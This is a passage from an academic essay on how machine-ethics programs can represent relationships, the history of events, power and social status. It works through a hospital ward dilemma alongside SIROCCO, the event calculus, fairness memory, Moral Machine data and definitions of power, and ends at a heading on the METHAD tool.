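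Many partialists would also limit loyalty for people who hold an office. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) uses several such cases, including a procurement officer who gives a contract to a friend's company although an unknown bidder is cheaper. The officer is spending other people's money, so the friendship may not count in the friend's favour at all. It might instead be a reason for someone else to make the decision. The ward manager is in a similar position.

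For this reason, both sides should usually want the program to record the tie. A partialist needs it to take account of loyalty, and an impartialist needs it to detect a conflict of interest. Leaving it out wouldn't prevent favouritism the way removing names from exam papers does, because the manager already knows who the nurse is. It would only remove a chance to correct for the friendship.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* treats the gap between what models predict and what they recommend as an inconsistency. This seems too strong, because a person can consistently believe that most people would protect a friend and that they ought not to. The paper raises a more serious worry about models that always discount loyalty. It notes that some traditions, including the Indian idea of *viśeṣa-dharma*, or context-specific duty, give relationships and roles a larger place in ethics,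 so such models reflect one side of an unresolved dispute.

Survey results can't settle that dispute, because they show how people judge rather than whether they judge correctly. Sauter and Schirmer leave the question open and suggest that the answer may depend on the use: a legal system might need to ignore ties that a personal assistant should respect. Their suggestion doesn't help much in the ward, where the manager is asking both as a friend and as an official.

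### What a label leaves out

Care ethicists have a more basic objection to representing relationships by type. They start from attention to particular people and their needs, and several of them draw on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, whom McLaren and Ashley also cite on how people fit principles to circumstances. On this view, what matters about the manager's friendship is what these two people know about each other, need from each other and have come to rely on each other for. The link "friend of" replaces all this with a type that fits millions of other pairs. Adding more types doesn't solve the problem. Reasoning from types also leads the program to work out what friends owe each other, when it should work out what this nurse needs from this manager.

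The usual reply is that a partial record is better than none. An adviser with a record of the link can at least ask how close the two people are and whether anyone else at the hospital knows. People also rely on labels in this way. A new colleague who hears that two people on the ward are friends learns a little useful information.

This reply works as long as the program treats the label as incomplete, rather than filling in the rest from what is typical. Truth-Teller assigns high trust to a lawyer and client because such relationships normally involve it, and would do so even if the lawyer had cheated the client for years. The scores from Earp and colleagues are averages, so they carry the same risk. If someone asks whether to take in a sick parent who used to beat them, a program given only the label "parent" that assumes the usual expectations of care could give worse advice than one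 given no information about the relationship.

A designer can reduce this risk by using typical expectations to choose questions, rather than as facts about the case. The graph can also keep the user's own words next to each link, since different relationships can produce the same link. The ward manager could say "We trained together and still talk most evenings" or "we were close until the promotion", and either would produce the same link to the nurse.

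## How can past events be represented?

A link such as "friend of" describes two people's current relationship. But many events that change a moral judgement are over by the time anyone asks for advice. Two patients may be in the same condition after the same operation, but if only one agreed to it, the surgeon has wronged the other. Handing over £100 can be a gift or the repayment of a debt, depending on whether there was an earlier loan. A hospital may respond differently to a nurse's third dosing error than to the first, even if the errors are identical.

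Even people who judge acts only by their consequences need some record of the past, because two earlier errors make another more likely. Others think that a promise to a dying friend still binds after the friend's death, even if nobody else knew of it.

### Two histories with the same present

Suppose the nurse made the medication error on Monday, and the ward manager asks the program for advice on Friday. In one history, the manager promised on Tuesday to support the nurse, and in the other, the manager made no promise. If the program receives only the present facts, the description is the same in both cases: the patient is well and unaware, the error is unreported, and the nurse still works on the ward.

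Many decision-making programs rely on the *Markov assumption*, which is that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the decision. Such a program follows a policy π, which assigns an action to each state. Let s(h) be the state at the end of history h. Suppose h₁ includes a promise and h₂ doesn't, but s(h₁) = s(h₂). Then π(s(h₁)) = π(s(h₂)), so the program must give the same advice in both cases. More training or a better moral principle can't help, because the program receives the same state either way.

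Designers usually represent a past event by adding a marker to the state. For example, chess software stores the right to castle alongside the position of the pieces, because a king that has moved may no longer castle and the position doesn't show whether it has moved. In the ward, the designer could add the marker "promise outstanding", which becomes true when the manager makes the promise and false when the manager keeps it or the nurse releases the manager from it.

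Each yes-or-no marker doubles the number of possible states, so ten markers multiply it by 1,024. A more serious problem is that the designer must know in advance which past events to mark. If the designer thought of promises but not of favours, the program keeps no record of the nurse's earlier help, and adding a marker for favours later won't recover it. The program could keep a complete log instead, but this would bring back the selection problem with more events to select from, because the program would have to work out which of the logged events are relevant.

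### Engineering cases as ordered events

Bruce McLaren, who built Truth-Teller with Kevin Ashley, also developed SIROCCO, a program that represents the events in each case. Its cases come from the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). According to NSPE, the seven-member board, created in 1954, has produced more than 650 opinions on how the engineers' code of ethics applies to particular situations.

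A person first translates a case into a restricted language, in which each event has an actor, a type from a fixed vocabulary and a position in time relative to other events. For example, an engineer might agree to keep a client's report confidential and then discover that the building is unsafe. If the engineer discovered the danger before agreeing, the case would contain the same events, but the agreement would conceal a known danger. An unordered list of features would not distinguish the two cases.

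SIROCCO then searches for past cases with a similar pattern of events and for provisions of the code that may apply. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that SIROCCO provides ethically relevant information but does not make a moral judgement itself.

The retrieval depends on what McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, calls extensional definition. A principle such as "protect the public" is too abstract for a program to apply by deduction. But when the board explains its decisions, it links such principles to specific facts, and over many cases these links show what the principle means in practice. In McLaren's test, SIROCCO was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to a new problem than either a version without the links or a program that searched the full text. McLaren and Ashley, in *Assessing Relevance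 with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, also found SIROCCO more accurate than competing approaches.

For comparison, McLaren removed only the links between principles and facts and kept the order of events. The result therefore supports learning from the board's explanations, but it doesn't show how much the order of events helped.

Translating cases by hand is slow, and language models can now do much of it. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a successor that uses a language model to extract nine kinds of component from a case, including actions and events, while a person reviews the results. For one of the board's cases, about an engineer who used AI, the system found three events, seven actions, 12 temporal relations between them and six causal chains, one of which the reviewer corrected. In one chain, a lack of competence leads to the violation of an obligation,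 which already includes a moral judgement as well as a causal claim.

Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, tested retrieval on 119 of the board's cases. Their structured methods were three to eight times as likely as random selection to find the precedents the board had cited, and did better than a method that compared whole sections of text. This is encouraging, but comparison with chance can make a system look better than it is. If random selection found 2% of the cited precedents, for example, a method with eight times that rate would still miss 84% of them. Rauch (2026), in *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, lists the order of events among the features that review boards weigh, so the test would be worth repeating with that order scrambled.

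### The event calculus

SIROCCO compares sequences of events, but it doesn't calculate what follows from them. The *event calculus*, a logical method for reasoning about change, does. It has events, which happen at particular times, and *fluents*, which are facts that can be true at one time and false at another. A fluent is true at time t if three conditions hold:

- An event happened before t.
- That event initiates the fluent, which means that it makes the fluent true.
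- No event between then and t terminates the fluent.

In the blog post *Encoding Covid-19 rules using Basic Event Calculus in s(CASP)*, an order to work from home initiates a requirement to do so, and a notice that someone's presence is necessary terminates it. The requirement continues until something ends it, so nobody has to repeat the order each day. Promises work in much the same way.

In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia use a modified event calculus to represent moral decisions. They implement it in answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy all the rules. Their program has separate models for actions, causes, what is good and what is right. The models of actions and causes compute what happens, without any ethics, and the other two evaluate it morally.

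The trolley case shows how such a program can derive what an agent caused or prevented. At the start, the trolley is heading for five people and will hit them unless something changes. Throwing the switch terminates the fact that the trolley is heading for the five and initiates the fact that it is heading for one other person. The collision with the one person depends on the new fact, so the program traces the collision back to the switch and concludes that the agent caused it. The collision with the five depended on the old fact, which the switch terminated, so the program concludes that the agent prevented it. The same method works for a chain with many steps and several agents, whereas the causal models described earlier covered a single choice.

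The program judges events by calculating how much good and harm each one does. As Dyoub and colleagues describe it, the program combines several weights into one number for each event and each group of people, and an event's total is its good effects minus its bad ones. The program can use the details of the history to find causes, but the final judgement still depends on numbers that someone has supplied.

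Silence was difficult to represent in the causal models because whether it caused anything depended on how the modeller wrote an equation. Berreby and her colleagues later treated omissions as a kind of event, so that silence can be part of a causal chain. They didn't claim to settle the philosophical dispute about whether omissions really are events.

Another difficulty arises when either of two events would have been enough to cause an outcome. If two colleagues both destroyed copies of a record, and either act alone would have hidden a mistake, then neither act counts as a cause under a simple but-for test, because the mistake would have stayed hidden if only one of them had acted. The question of which events brought about an outcome in a particular history is called *actual causality*. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) implements it in answer set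 programming.

### The ward as a timeline

The event calculus can represent the history that the earlier model of the ward left out.

| Time | Event | Facts it initiates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager makes a mistake | The manager's mistake is unreported |
| 2 | The nurse covers for the manager | The nurse knows about the mistake; the manager owes the nurse a favour |
| 3 | The nurse makes the medication error | The nurse's error is unreported; the patient is unaware |
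| 4 | The manager promises support | The manager has an outstanding promise to the nurse |

No event has terminated any of these six facts, so all of them are still true when the manager asks for advice at time 5. If the hospital would have found the manager's mistake in an audit, the program can also derive that the nurse prevented the discovery.

Writing the timeline shows that the original description didn't say whether the promise came before or after the nurse's error. A promise made before the error could be a general assurance to a junior colleague that may never have been meant to cover an error with a patient. A promise made afterwards sounds more like an offer to keep quiet, and many people think that a promise to do something wrong binds weakly or not at all. The table places the promise after the error, but a program would accept either order.

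The designer also has to decide whether reporting the error always breaks the promise. One rule could treat any report as breaking it. Another could allow the manager to report the error and still keep the promise by speaking up for the nurse at the hearing. The second rule seems better, but it requires the program to represent what the manager promised, which "promise outstanding" doesn't include.

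Unlike the other entries, the favour depends on a moral judgement as well as on fact. Even if the nurse covered for the manager, some people would say that helping to hide a mistake creates no debt. It would be better to leave the favour out of the timeline and derive it from a separate moral rule, as the division between models in Berreby and colleagues' program suggests, so that people who disagree about the debt could use the same timeline.

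### Fair shares over several rounds

History also matters when a program distributes something over time. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of distributing 80,000 vaccines between two countries, A and B, over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to A for two months, then 20,000 a month to B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. The table shows the running totals, in thousands.

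| After month | Plan 1: A | Plan 1: B | Plan 2: A | Plan 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Both plans end with 40,000 vaccines for each country, so they look equally fair if checked only at the end. But under the first plan, country B has nothing for the first two months, when vaccines might have saved lives. Alamdari and colleagues therefore define fairness with three functions. One measures how well each party has done so far, one determines when to check, and one combines the results of the checks. If each check measures the gap between the countries and the gaps are added, monthly checks of the first plan give 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 0, a total of 80,000, while the total for the second plan is zero.

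How the program combines the checks is also a moral choice. Suppose the first plan runs for another four months with the order reversed, so that B gets its vaccines first. The monthly gaps add another 80,000, and the plan looks twice as unfair. Alamdari and colleagues also offer a measure that records who was ahead, by subtracting the average from each party's total at every check. On this measure, A's advantage over the first four months sums to +40,000 and its disadvantage over the next four to −40,000, so they cancel out. That seems right for two children taking turns with a toy, but it is less convincing for countries, because the people in B who fell ill while waiting may gain nothing from B's later turn.

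A program with information about only the current shipment can't follow any of these rules, so Alamdari and colleagues add a memory to its state, such as a running total for each party. They prove that a finite memory is enough only under certain conditions, including that the measure of how well the parties have done takes a limited number of values. A count of 24 doughnuts meets this condition, unlike a count that can grow forever. In practice, a designer can often store the growing count anyway, because the program won't run long enough for it to exceed the memory.

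One experiment compared several kinds of memory in a simulated shop that bakes 100 doughnuts, one at a time, for five customers, each of whom is at the counter 80% of the time. The best learning program kept a tally for each customer and also practised on imagined tallies, so it learned about many possible pasts from each real step. Another program had no tally and used a neural network that learned what to remember. It did better than some of the programs with a hand-designed memory, but worse than the best one.

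Even with the learned memory, the designers decided in advance which events mattered, because its training rewarded it for fairness according to the number of doughnuts each customer had received. In a second simulation, about loans, the tallies counted only how many loans each of two groups had received, so they couldn't show whether one member of a group had received all of that group's loans.

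### Whose account goes into the record?

Nobody in these simulations disputes who got which doughnut, but people often disagree about a shared past, and a timeline written by one of them can hide the disagreement. The manager might enter "promised support", while the nurse remembers a promise to say nothing. Once either version is entered as an event, the rest of the program treats it as fact.

A safer design would record claims, such as "the nurse says that the manager promised silence", with who made them and when. The program could then run the calculation once for each account, much as Icard and colleagues ran the same causal rules on a speaker's beliefs and on the true facts. If the advice is the same each time, nobody needs to settle the dispute. If it differs, the program can show the manager which disputed fact the advice depends on. Ten independent disputes would produce 1,024 combinations,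 so this is practical only for a few important ones, and the program would still lack accounts from people nobody has asked.

A timeline's starting point can mislead even if every entry is true. If the ward's timeline begins with the medication error, it shows only the nurse doing anything wrong. Starting one event earlier adds a cover-up by the nurse, and only the full timeline shows who made the mistake. Since every timeline has to start somewhere, a program could at least check whether anything earlier would change how the people involved see the case.

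### When does an old wrong stop counting?

One approach is to set a cut-off date. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid because the code and the law have changed. This is a sensible reason to distrust an old ruling, but the conduct it describes may still matter to the people who were harmed.

Another approach is to give older events less weight, which *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes partly to keep the memory of past events from growing with the length of the history. For example, if a program multiplies its running total by 0.9 each month before adding anything new, an event keeps 28% of its original weight after a year and 8% after two. The total can never exceed ten times the largest monthly amount.

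Letting events fade with time suits some uses of the past. An error from ten years ago is weak evidence of how careful a nurse is today, and a hospital might reasonably let a formal warning expire. But a promise to repay a loan in five years doesn't get weaker each month. The obligation lasts until the borrower repays the money or the lender forgives the debt, which the event calculus can represent as a terminating event. A hidden wrong may even become more serious with time, since each month of silence is another month in which the person could have admitted it. A single rate of fading for the whole ward timeline would therefore be a mistake, because the manager's old slip may deserve little weight as evidence of carelessness even though the duty to disclose it remains until somebody does.

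## How can power and social status be represented?

Power can affect people without anyone using it, so a program can't recover it from a record of events. Suppose a nurse covered for a mistake by the ward manager, who decides whether to renew the nurse's contract. The nurse knows this and may have acted with the renewal in mind. But if the manager has never mentioned the contract, a timeline of what people did on the ward has no entry for it.

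Status is easier to record than power. Designers usually code it as an attribute of one person, such as "executive" or "junior". Power is a relation between people, and knowing everyone's status doesn't reveal who has power over whom. A senior surgeon outranks the ward manager in most people's eyes but may have no say over a nurse's contract.

Some datasets leave out both power and social status. Kumar and Jurgens's UniMoral dataset lists nine factors that influence moral decisions, including relationships, responsibilities and politeness, but not power or status. It does include a measure of "power distance", which is how far people accept unequal power, but this describes the people who answered the dilemmas rather than the dilemmas themselves.

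### Status in the Moral Machine

The largest dataset on status and moral choice comes from the Moral Machine, the online experiment about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part between June 2016 and December 2017.

In each dilemma, the car's brakes have failed and it will kill one of two groups, each with one to five characters. The user clicks on the outcome they prefer. The dilemmas vary nine factors:

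- humans or pets
- more or fewer lives
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- pedestrians who cross legally or illegally
- passengers or pedestrians
- staying on course or swerving

A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 focus on the first six factors, with two dilemmas per factor. The last three factors vary at random throughout, which gives about 26 million possible dilemmas.

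For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more likely users were to spare characters on one side of it than on the other, averaging over everything else in the dilemma. The difference for age was 0.49, so users spared the young about three times out of four. The difference for staying on course over swerving was only 0.06. Users most strongly preferred to spare humans, more lives and the young. Their preference for executives over homeless people was weaker but clear.

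Almost half a million users also answered questions about themselves. The preference for higher status appeared in every group that Awad and colleagues compared, including people with incomes below $10,000 a year. This is weaker evidence about poor people's views than it seems, because most users were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties, and some low-income users were probably students.

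The preference for higher status varied a good deal between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their answers on all nine factors. The preference was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France. Across 98 countries, the preference was stronger where incomes were more unequal. The researchers suggest that daily contact with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may influence both a country's economy and its people's answers. On either explanation, a program that set its weight for status from a country's answers would partly reflect that country's attitude to inequality.

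In the supplement to their paper, Awad and colleagues describe three levels of "social value". Homeless people and criminals were low, ordinary men and women were neutral, and executives, doctors and pregnant women were high. They say these levels reflect common perceptions, which they do not endorse. For the published result on status, they compared only homeless people and executives.

This is cleaner, since pregnancy isn't a social rank, but a homeless person and an executive still differ in more than rank. One of them has no home, and probably has less money and worse health. A user might spare the executive out of admiration or because they imagine that the executive supports a family, and the choice would look the same either way. Users could also see exactly who was who, whereas a real car would have to guess that someone was homeless from signs such as a sleeping bag.

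### The rule against personal features

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had taken the opposite approach a year earlier. Its ninth rule forbids any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. The rule doesn't list social status, but "any distinction" presumably covers it.

Awad and colleagues point out that this rule conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young, and they expect a backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child. In their later proposal for consulting the public, they call the same rule "difficult to argue against". Both remarks may be right, since people can accept a principle in the abstract and go against it when they see a child on the road.

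Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the format of the Moral Machine produced much of the clash, because users had no way to say that a feature shouldn't count. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. Some had to choose between two groups, while others could also choose to treat both equally. Among those who had to choose between groups, 87.7% saved women over men, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

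The Moral Machine team, replying to Bigman and Gray, objected that the first two options specified whom the car would kill, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third option was to decide who lives and who dies without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. The wording may not explain the whole drop, since the two studies also recruited people differently. But 84.7% still wanted the car to ignore status. The main exception to the preference for equal treatment was obeying the law, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who did so.

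The reply also contains the best evidence on status, from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, users could adjust a slider for each of nine factors to show how much it should matter. Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own choices, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. More than 585,000 people moved at least one slider. The slider positions broadly matched people's choices for every factor except status, where their choices had favoured executives but they used the slider to ask for equal treatment.

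The Moral Machine team take this as a sign of an implicit bias that users would not want a car to act on. That seems the most natural reading, although some users may have wanted to look fair. Either way, a program that learned only from the choices would have adopted a preference that the same users rejected when they could see it.

### Status as worth and status as evidence

A program may sometimes need information about a person's status. Suppose two patients leave hospital after the same operation, each with a wound to keep clean, and one of them is homeless. Homelessness makes an infection more likely, though it doesn't make the patient's recovery matter less. If the designer leaves out homelessness, both patients get the same discharge plan, which suits only one of them. But if it is included, a program trained on past decisions may learn from staff who expected homeless patients to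 ignore instructions and offered them less help.

One option is to record the need itself, such as "has nowhere clean to change a dressing". This removes most of the temptation to rank people. But the form then covers only the needs its designer thought of, and knowing that a patient is homeless often prompts someone to ask about dressings.

The German rules suggest another approach, in which designers specify which decisions each feature may affect. Under the fifth rule, vehicles should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, so a car has to recognise a child or a person with a walking frame early enough to slow down. The ninth rule forbids the car to use the same information when it can no longer avoid hitting someone. The two rules are consistent because they apply to different decisions. In the hospital, a designer could similarly let homelessness affect the discharge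 plan but not the patient's place in the queue for surgery.

Bigman and Gray suggest that cars could value lives equally by ignoring personal features or by failing to detect them. Ignoring a feature in one decision is compatible with the fifth rule, but a car that can't detect a walking frame can't give more room to the person using it. Leaving features out of the data also makes unfairness harder to find. If cars hit wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians, nobody could learn this from logs that don't record wheelchairs.

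To check whether a program uses status only as evidence, a researcher can change a person's status but not their needs. The advice should normally stay the same. The researcher can then change the needs but not the status, and the advice may well change.

### Changing the person in the case

Recent experiments on language models vary who is involved in a dilemma, but few separate status from need. In one example from *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), a self-driving car must sacrifice either two homeless people or two executives. The model's written reasoning describes any preference based on social position as discriminatory and a coin flip as better. The model then chooses to save the homeless people, on the grounds that they may lack the resources to recover from injury.

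The model rejects status as a measure of worth but then uses it as evidence of vulnerability. That would be sensible in many decisions. Here, though, the car kills one pair and spares the other, so access to medical care afterwards has little bearing on which pair to spare.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five frontier models and includes two versions of a theft from a supermarket. In one, a working-class parent takes food because a paycheck is late, and the printed answer is that this is permissible because of the duty to care for the children. In the other, a middle-class professional simply doesn't pay, and the answer is that this is not permissible. Class, need and the presence of children all change together, so the pair can't show which of them mattered. Two more versions would help:

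| | Pay is late and the children are hungry | Could pay but doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Working-class parent | Tested | Missing |
| Middle-class parent | Missing | Similar case tested, with no children mentioned |

If the answers varied by column, the model would be responding to need. A difference between the rows would suggest that class affected the answers independently of need.

Other studies change little except the person. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) varies who is on the side track in a trolley case. The model recommended pulling the lever whether this would kill a wealthy person, a convicted criminal, a foreign visitor, an elderly person or a child. In some other versions from the same set it gave no clear answer, and in one it advised doing nothing. The uniform verdicts are mildly reassuring, but a yes-or-no verdict can miss small differences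 in how the model treats each victim. If pulling the lever saves several people, as in the usual version, the number of lives saved could hide a small bias against one kind of victim.

Larger sets of cases can reveal smaller effects. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) writes 550 sentences in 27 versions each, differing only in gender and pronoun, and tests all 14,850 on models from six families. The best-performing model was 19.6% more likely to judge a sentence "fair" if it was about a non-binary person in the third-person singular. The conduct was the same in every version, so the person's identity can hardly have been evidence of anything relevant.

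None of these experiments tests power. Making the victim wealthy changes an attribute of the victim but gives them no power over whoever controls the lever.

### Three definitions of power

To represent power, a designer first has to decide what it is. Three well-known definitions require different information.

The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in 1962 that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Dependence increases with how much B wants something that A controls, and decreases if B can get it elsewhere. A program therefore needs to represent what the nurse wants, who controls it and what the alternatives are. Emerson didn't give a formula for calculating dependence, but a simple one would multiply how much B values the thing by the chance that B can't get it elsewhere. If the nurse values staying in the country at 10 and has a 20% chance of finding another hospital that would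 sponsor the visa, the nurse's dependence is 10 × 0.8 = 8. With a 90% chance, it drops to 1, even if conditions in the ward stay the same.

Under Emerson's definition, the nurse also has power over the manager, because the manager depends on the nurse to keep the old mistake hidden. Even if they depended on each other equally, each would still have the power to put pressure on the other, which may be why neither has reported anything.

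In 1913, the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld defined a legal power as the ability to change legal relations, such as rights and duties, by one's own act. The manager has such a power if the hospital's rules authorise the manager to renew or end the contract. The program needs those rules, including who may act and under what conditions. The manager has no legal power over the visa, because only the government can cancel it. The nurse's knowledge of the old mistake isn't a legal power either, because telling the hospital would not in itself change the manager's contract, although it might prompt someone with that authority to change it.

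If the idea is extended from law to morality, it covers a kind of power that dependence does not. The nurse can release the manager from the promise of support, which ends the manager's duty to keep it. Even a person with very little influence can have this kind of power.

Republican political philosophers, such as Philip Pettit, define *domination* as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to consider the interests of those affected. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. To apply this definition, a program needs information about what the more powerful person could do without having to answer for it. This includes which appeals, reviews and penalties are available, even though nobody has used most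 of them in the case at hand.

The definitions can disagree when the facts of the ward change:

| Change | Dependence | Legal power | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another hospital offers the nurse a job and a visa | Falls sharply | No change | Falls, because the nurse can leave |
| The nurse can appeal to an independent panel | Falls if the panel often overrules managers | The panel gains a power to reverse the decision | Falls |
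| Only the director may sign contracts, but always follows the manager's advice | No change | The manager loses it | Little change |

For advice about the report, dependence is probably the most useful of the three, because it shows what the nurse could lose by crossing the manager. Domination is better for deciding what to fix, since it points to missing safeguards. Legal power is the easiest to look up, but the director's rubber stamp shows the danger of relying on it alone.

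### Disadvantages that interact

Many models add up the effects of separate features, which can make them badly wrong about people with several disadvantages. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw illustrated this problem in 1989 with a lawsuit that Black women had brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so they had the least seniority and lost their jobs when it laid workers off by seniority. The court noted that the company had hired white women before 1964, and it refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in a single claim. Checking race and sex separately did not show what had happened to Black women.

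The ward has an interaction of its own. Suppose losing the contract does 2 units of harm to a nurse who is a citizen, and a visa tied to the employer does 1 unit of harm, through worry, to a nurse whose contract is safe. Adding these gives 3 for a nurse with both problems. But that nurse has to leave the country, and the true harm might be 10. With c for a lost contract and v for a tied visa, each either 0 or 1, the designer can write

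harm = 2c + v + 7cv

An interaction term counts only when both of its attributes are present, and it is difficult to know which of these terms to include. *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (2025) tests GPT and Claude on 20 protected attributes in seven groups, and examines how the models make trade-offs when a dilemma involves several of them. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Some combinations are impossible, such as being both young and old, but the rest are too many for any experiment to cover.

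The Moral Machine avoids the problem by averaging, and its set of characters excludes many combinations. It has male and female executives but no elderly ones, and its only homeless character has no stated gender. The data therefore can't show whether people would treat a homeless woman differently from a homeless man.

Sometimes a designer can record the mechanism that makes two problems worse together. In a causal model, `visa_lost := contract_lost and visa_tied` shows why losing a contract is so much worse for someone whose visa is tied to it, and the program needs no separate weight for the pair. This works only if someone understands the mechanism, and prejudice against a particular group doesn't usually reduce to one equation.

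### Injustice that no single case contains

In 2021 the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued more broadly that unjust algorithms reflect social structures and their history, so correcting a dataset or a fairness measure does not remove the cause. She wanted designers to start from the people a system harms most, and to be willing to conclude that nobody should build it.

Her argument, applied to the ward, shifts attention from the manager's choice to the rule that ties a nurse's right to stay to one employer. A program that advises case by case treats that rule as fixed and may be unable to learn that it matters. If every foreign nurse in its training cases has a tied visa, comparing those cases cannot show what effect the tie has.

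Some injustice is also visible only when cases are compared. Suppose managers report 30 of 40 errors by foreign nurses and 10 of 40 similar errors by citizens. Each report might be defensible, because each patient had a right to know. The unfairness is the difference in reporting rates, which no list of a single case's features includes. Equal rates wouldn't fully answer Birhane's criticism, since the same report would still harm a foreign nurse far more than a citizen.

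This is a strong argument against treating a good description as a guarantee of justice, but a weaker one against describing cases at all. The manager has to decide about this nurse and this patient while the visa rule is still in force. An adviser that ignored the visa because the real problem is political would make things worse for the nurse, whom the rule already harms. Birhane's argument also depends on case records, because nobody could compare reports about foreign nurses with reports about citizens without knowing which nurses were foreign.

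### Dependence, exit and voice

A program can therefore do something useful with a short record for each pair of people. It could cover dependence, together with two terms that the economist Albert Hirschman made familiar in 1970: *exit*, which means leaving, and *voice*, which means objecting. For the manager's power over the other two people, the record might look like this:

| | Nurse | Patient |
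|---|---|---|
| Dependence: what do they need that the manager controls? | The contract, and through it the visa | The truth about the error |
| Exit: where else could they get it? | Unknown; another hospital would have to sponsor the visa | Perhaps from the nurse, but the patient doesn't know there is anything to ask |
| Voice: can they object safely? | Perhaps through a union, if the manager can't retaliate | No, because they are unaware |

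The record doesn't specify how much any of these facts should count, but it can change the advice. The nurse's column gives a reason to move the contract decision to someone else before the manager files a report, and to doubt that the nurse would speak freely if the manager asked for agreement to a plan. The patient's column shows that the patient can neither leave nor complain, and so depends entirely on others to raise the matter. A company executive in the patient's position would be just as dependent, even though a status score would have marked the executive as powerful.

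A hospital could also check, over many cases, whether the staff whom managers report tend to be those who can't leave their jobs. This wouldn't identify the cause, but it could show that a series of reasonable decisions had been made mostly against people who couldn't contest them.

The record could also put the nurse at risk, because a manager who reads it learns how much the nurse has to lose and that the nurse may have nowhere else to go. A manager who hadn't known about the visa could then use it to threaten the nurse. The designer would have to keep the nurse's answers from the manager, even though the manager is the one asking for advice.

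## Can questionnaires and checklists bring out missing facts?

A program may be able to represent a fact, such as the nurse's visa in the ward case, but never receive it because the manager sees no reason to mention it. *Structured elicitation* means using a fixed procedure to get facts from people instead of waiting for them to volunteer information. The public surveys described earlier used it to choose which features should count in general, but here the aim is to learn the facts of one case. Designers can use the same list of topics for every case, feed questionnaire answers into an algorithm, or have a program write questions for each case.

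### Fixed lists of topics

Many clinical ethicists use the *four-topics method* from Albert Jonsen, Mark Siegler and William Winslade's 1982 textbook *Clinical Ethics*, in which staff discuss a case under four headings. *Medical indications* covers the patient's condition, medical history and what treatment could achieve. *Patient preferences* covers what the patient wants and whether they can decide for themselves. *Quality of life* covers the patient's prospects with and without treatment. *Contextual features* covers matters such as family, money, law, religion and conflicts of interest among staff. In the ward case, staff would probably identify the friendship as a conflict of interest under this last heading. They could more easily miss the old favour, because the method's questions about the past mostly concern the patient.

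The bioethicist Ben Mepham developed the *ethical matrix* in the 1990s to assess new technologies in food and farming. Each row is an affected group and each column is one of three principles: wellbeing, autonomy and fairness. For a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, the groups were farmers, consumers, the cows and the natural environment, so the matrix had 12 cells. An empty cell prompts the user to think about an interest they may have overlooked. A matrix for the ward would have a cell for the patient's autonomy, where the manager would have to write that the patient doesn't know about the error. But each cell belongs to one group, so the matrix has no obvious place for a promise between two people or for one person's control over another's job.

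In 1991 the management scholar Thomas Jones proposed six factors that make up the *moral intensity* of an issue:

- magnitude of consequences, the total harm or benefit
- social consensus, how far people agree that the act is right or wrong
- probability of effect
- temporal immediacy, how soon the effect will come
- proximity, how close the decision-maker feels to the people affected
- concentration of effect, whether it falls heavily on a few people or lightly on many

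These factors concern how pressing a moral issue is, rather than which option is right. *Developing a roadmap for the moral programming of smart technology* (Wernaart, 2020) therefore uses moral intensity to help decide who should have authority over a program's ethics. An engineer might decide how much weight a shopping chatbot should give to small differences in energy use, but legislators should decide whether it may mislead customers into buying greener products. In the ward, considering proximity could make the manager's judgment worse, because the manager feels close to the nurse and hardly knows the patient.

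| | Relationships | History | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four topics | Family and conflicts of interest | Mainly the patient's medical history and earlier wishes | Partly, through conflicts of interest |
| Ethical matrix | No | No | No |
| Moral intensity | Only how close the decision-maker feels | No | No |

Users can add their own items to these lists, and an experienced ethicist would. But the lists give an inexperienced user little help with promises, favours or dependence, which are also the facts the manager has most reason to leave out.

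### METHAD: twenty answers and a recommendation

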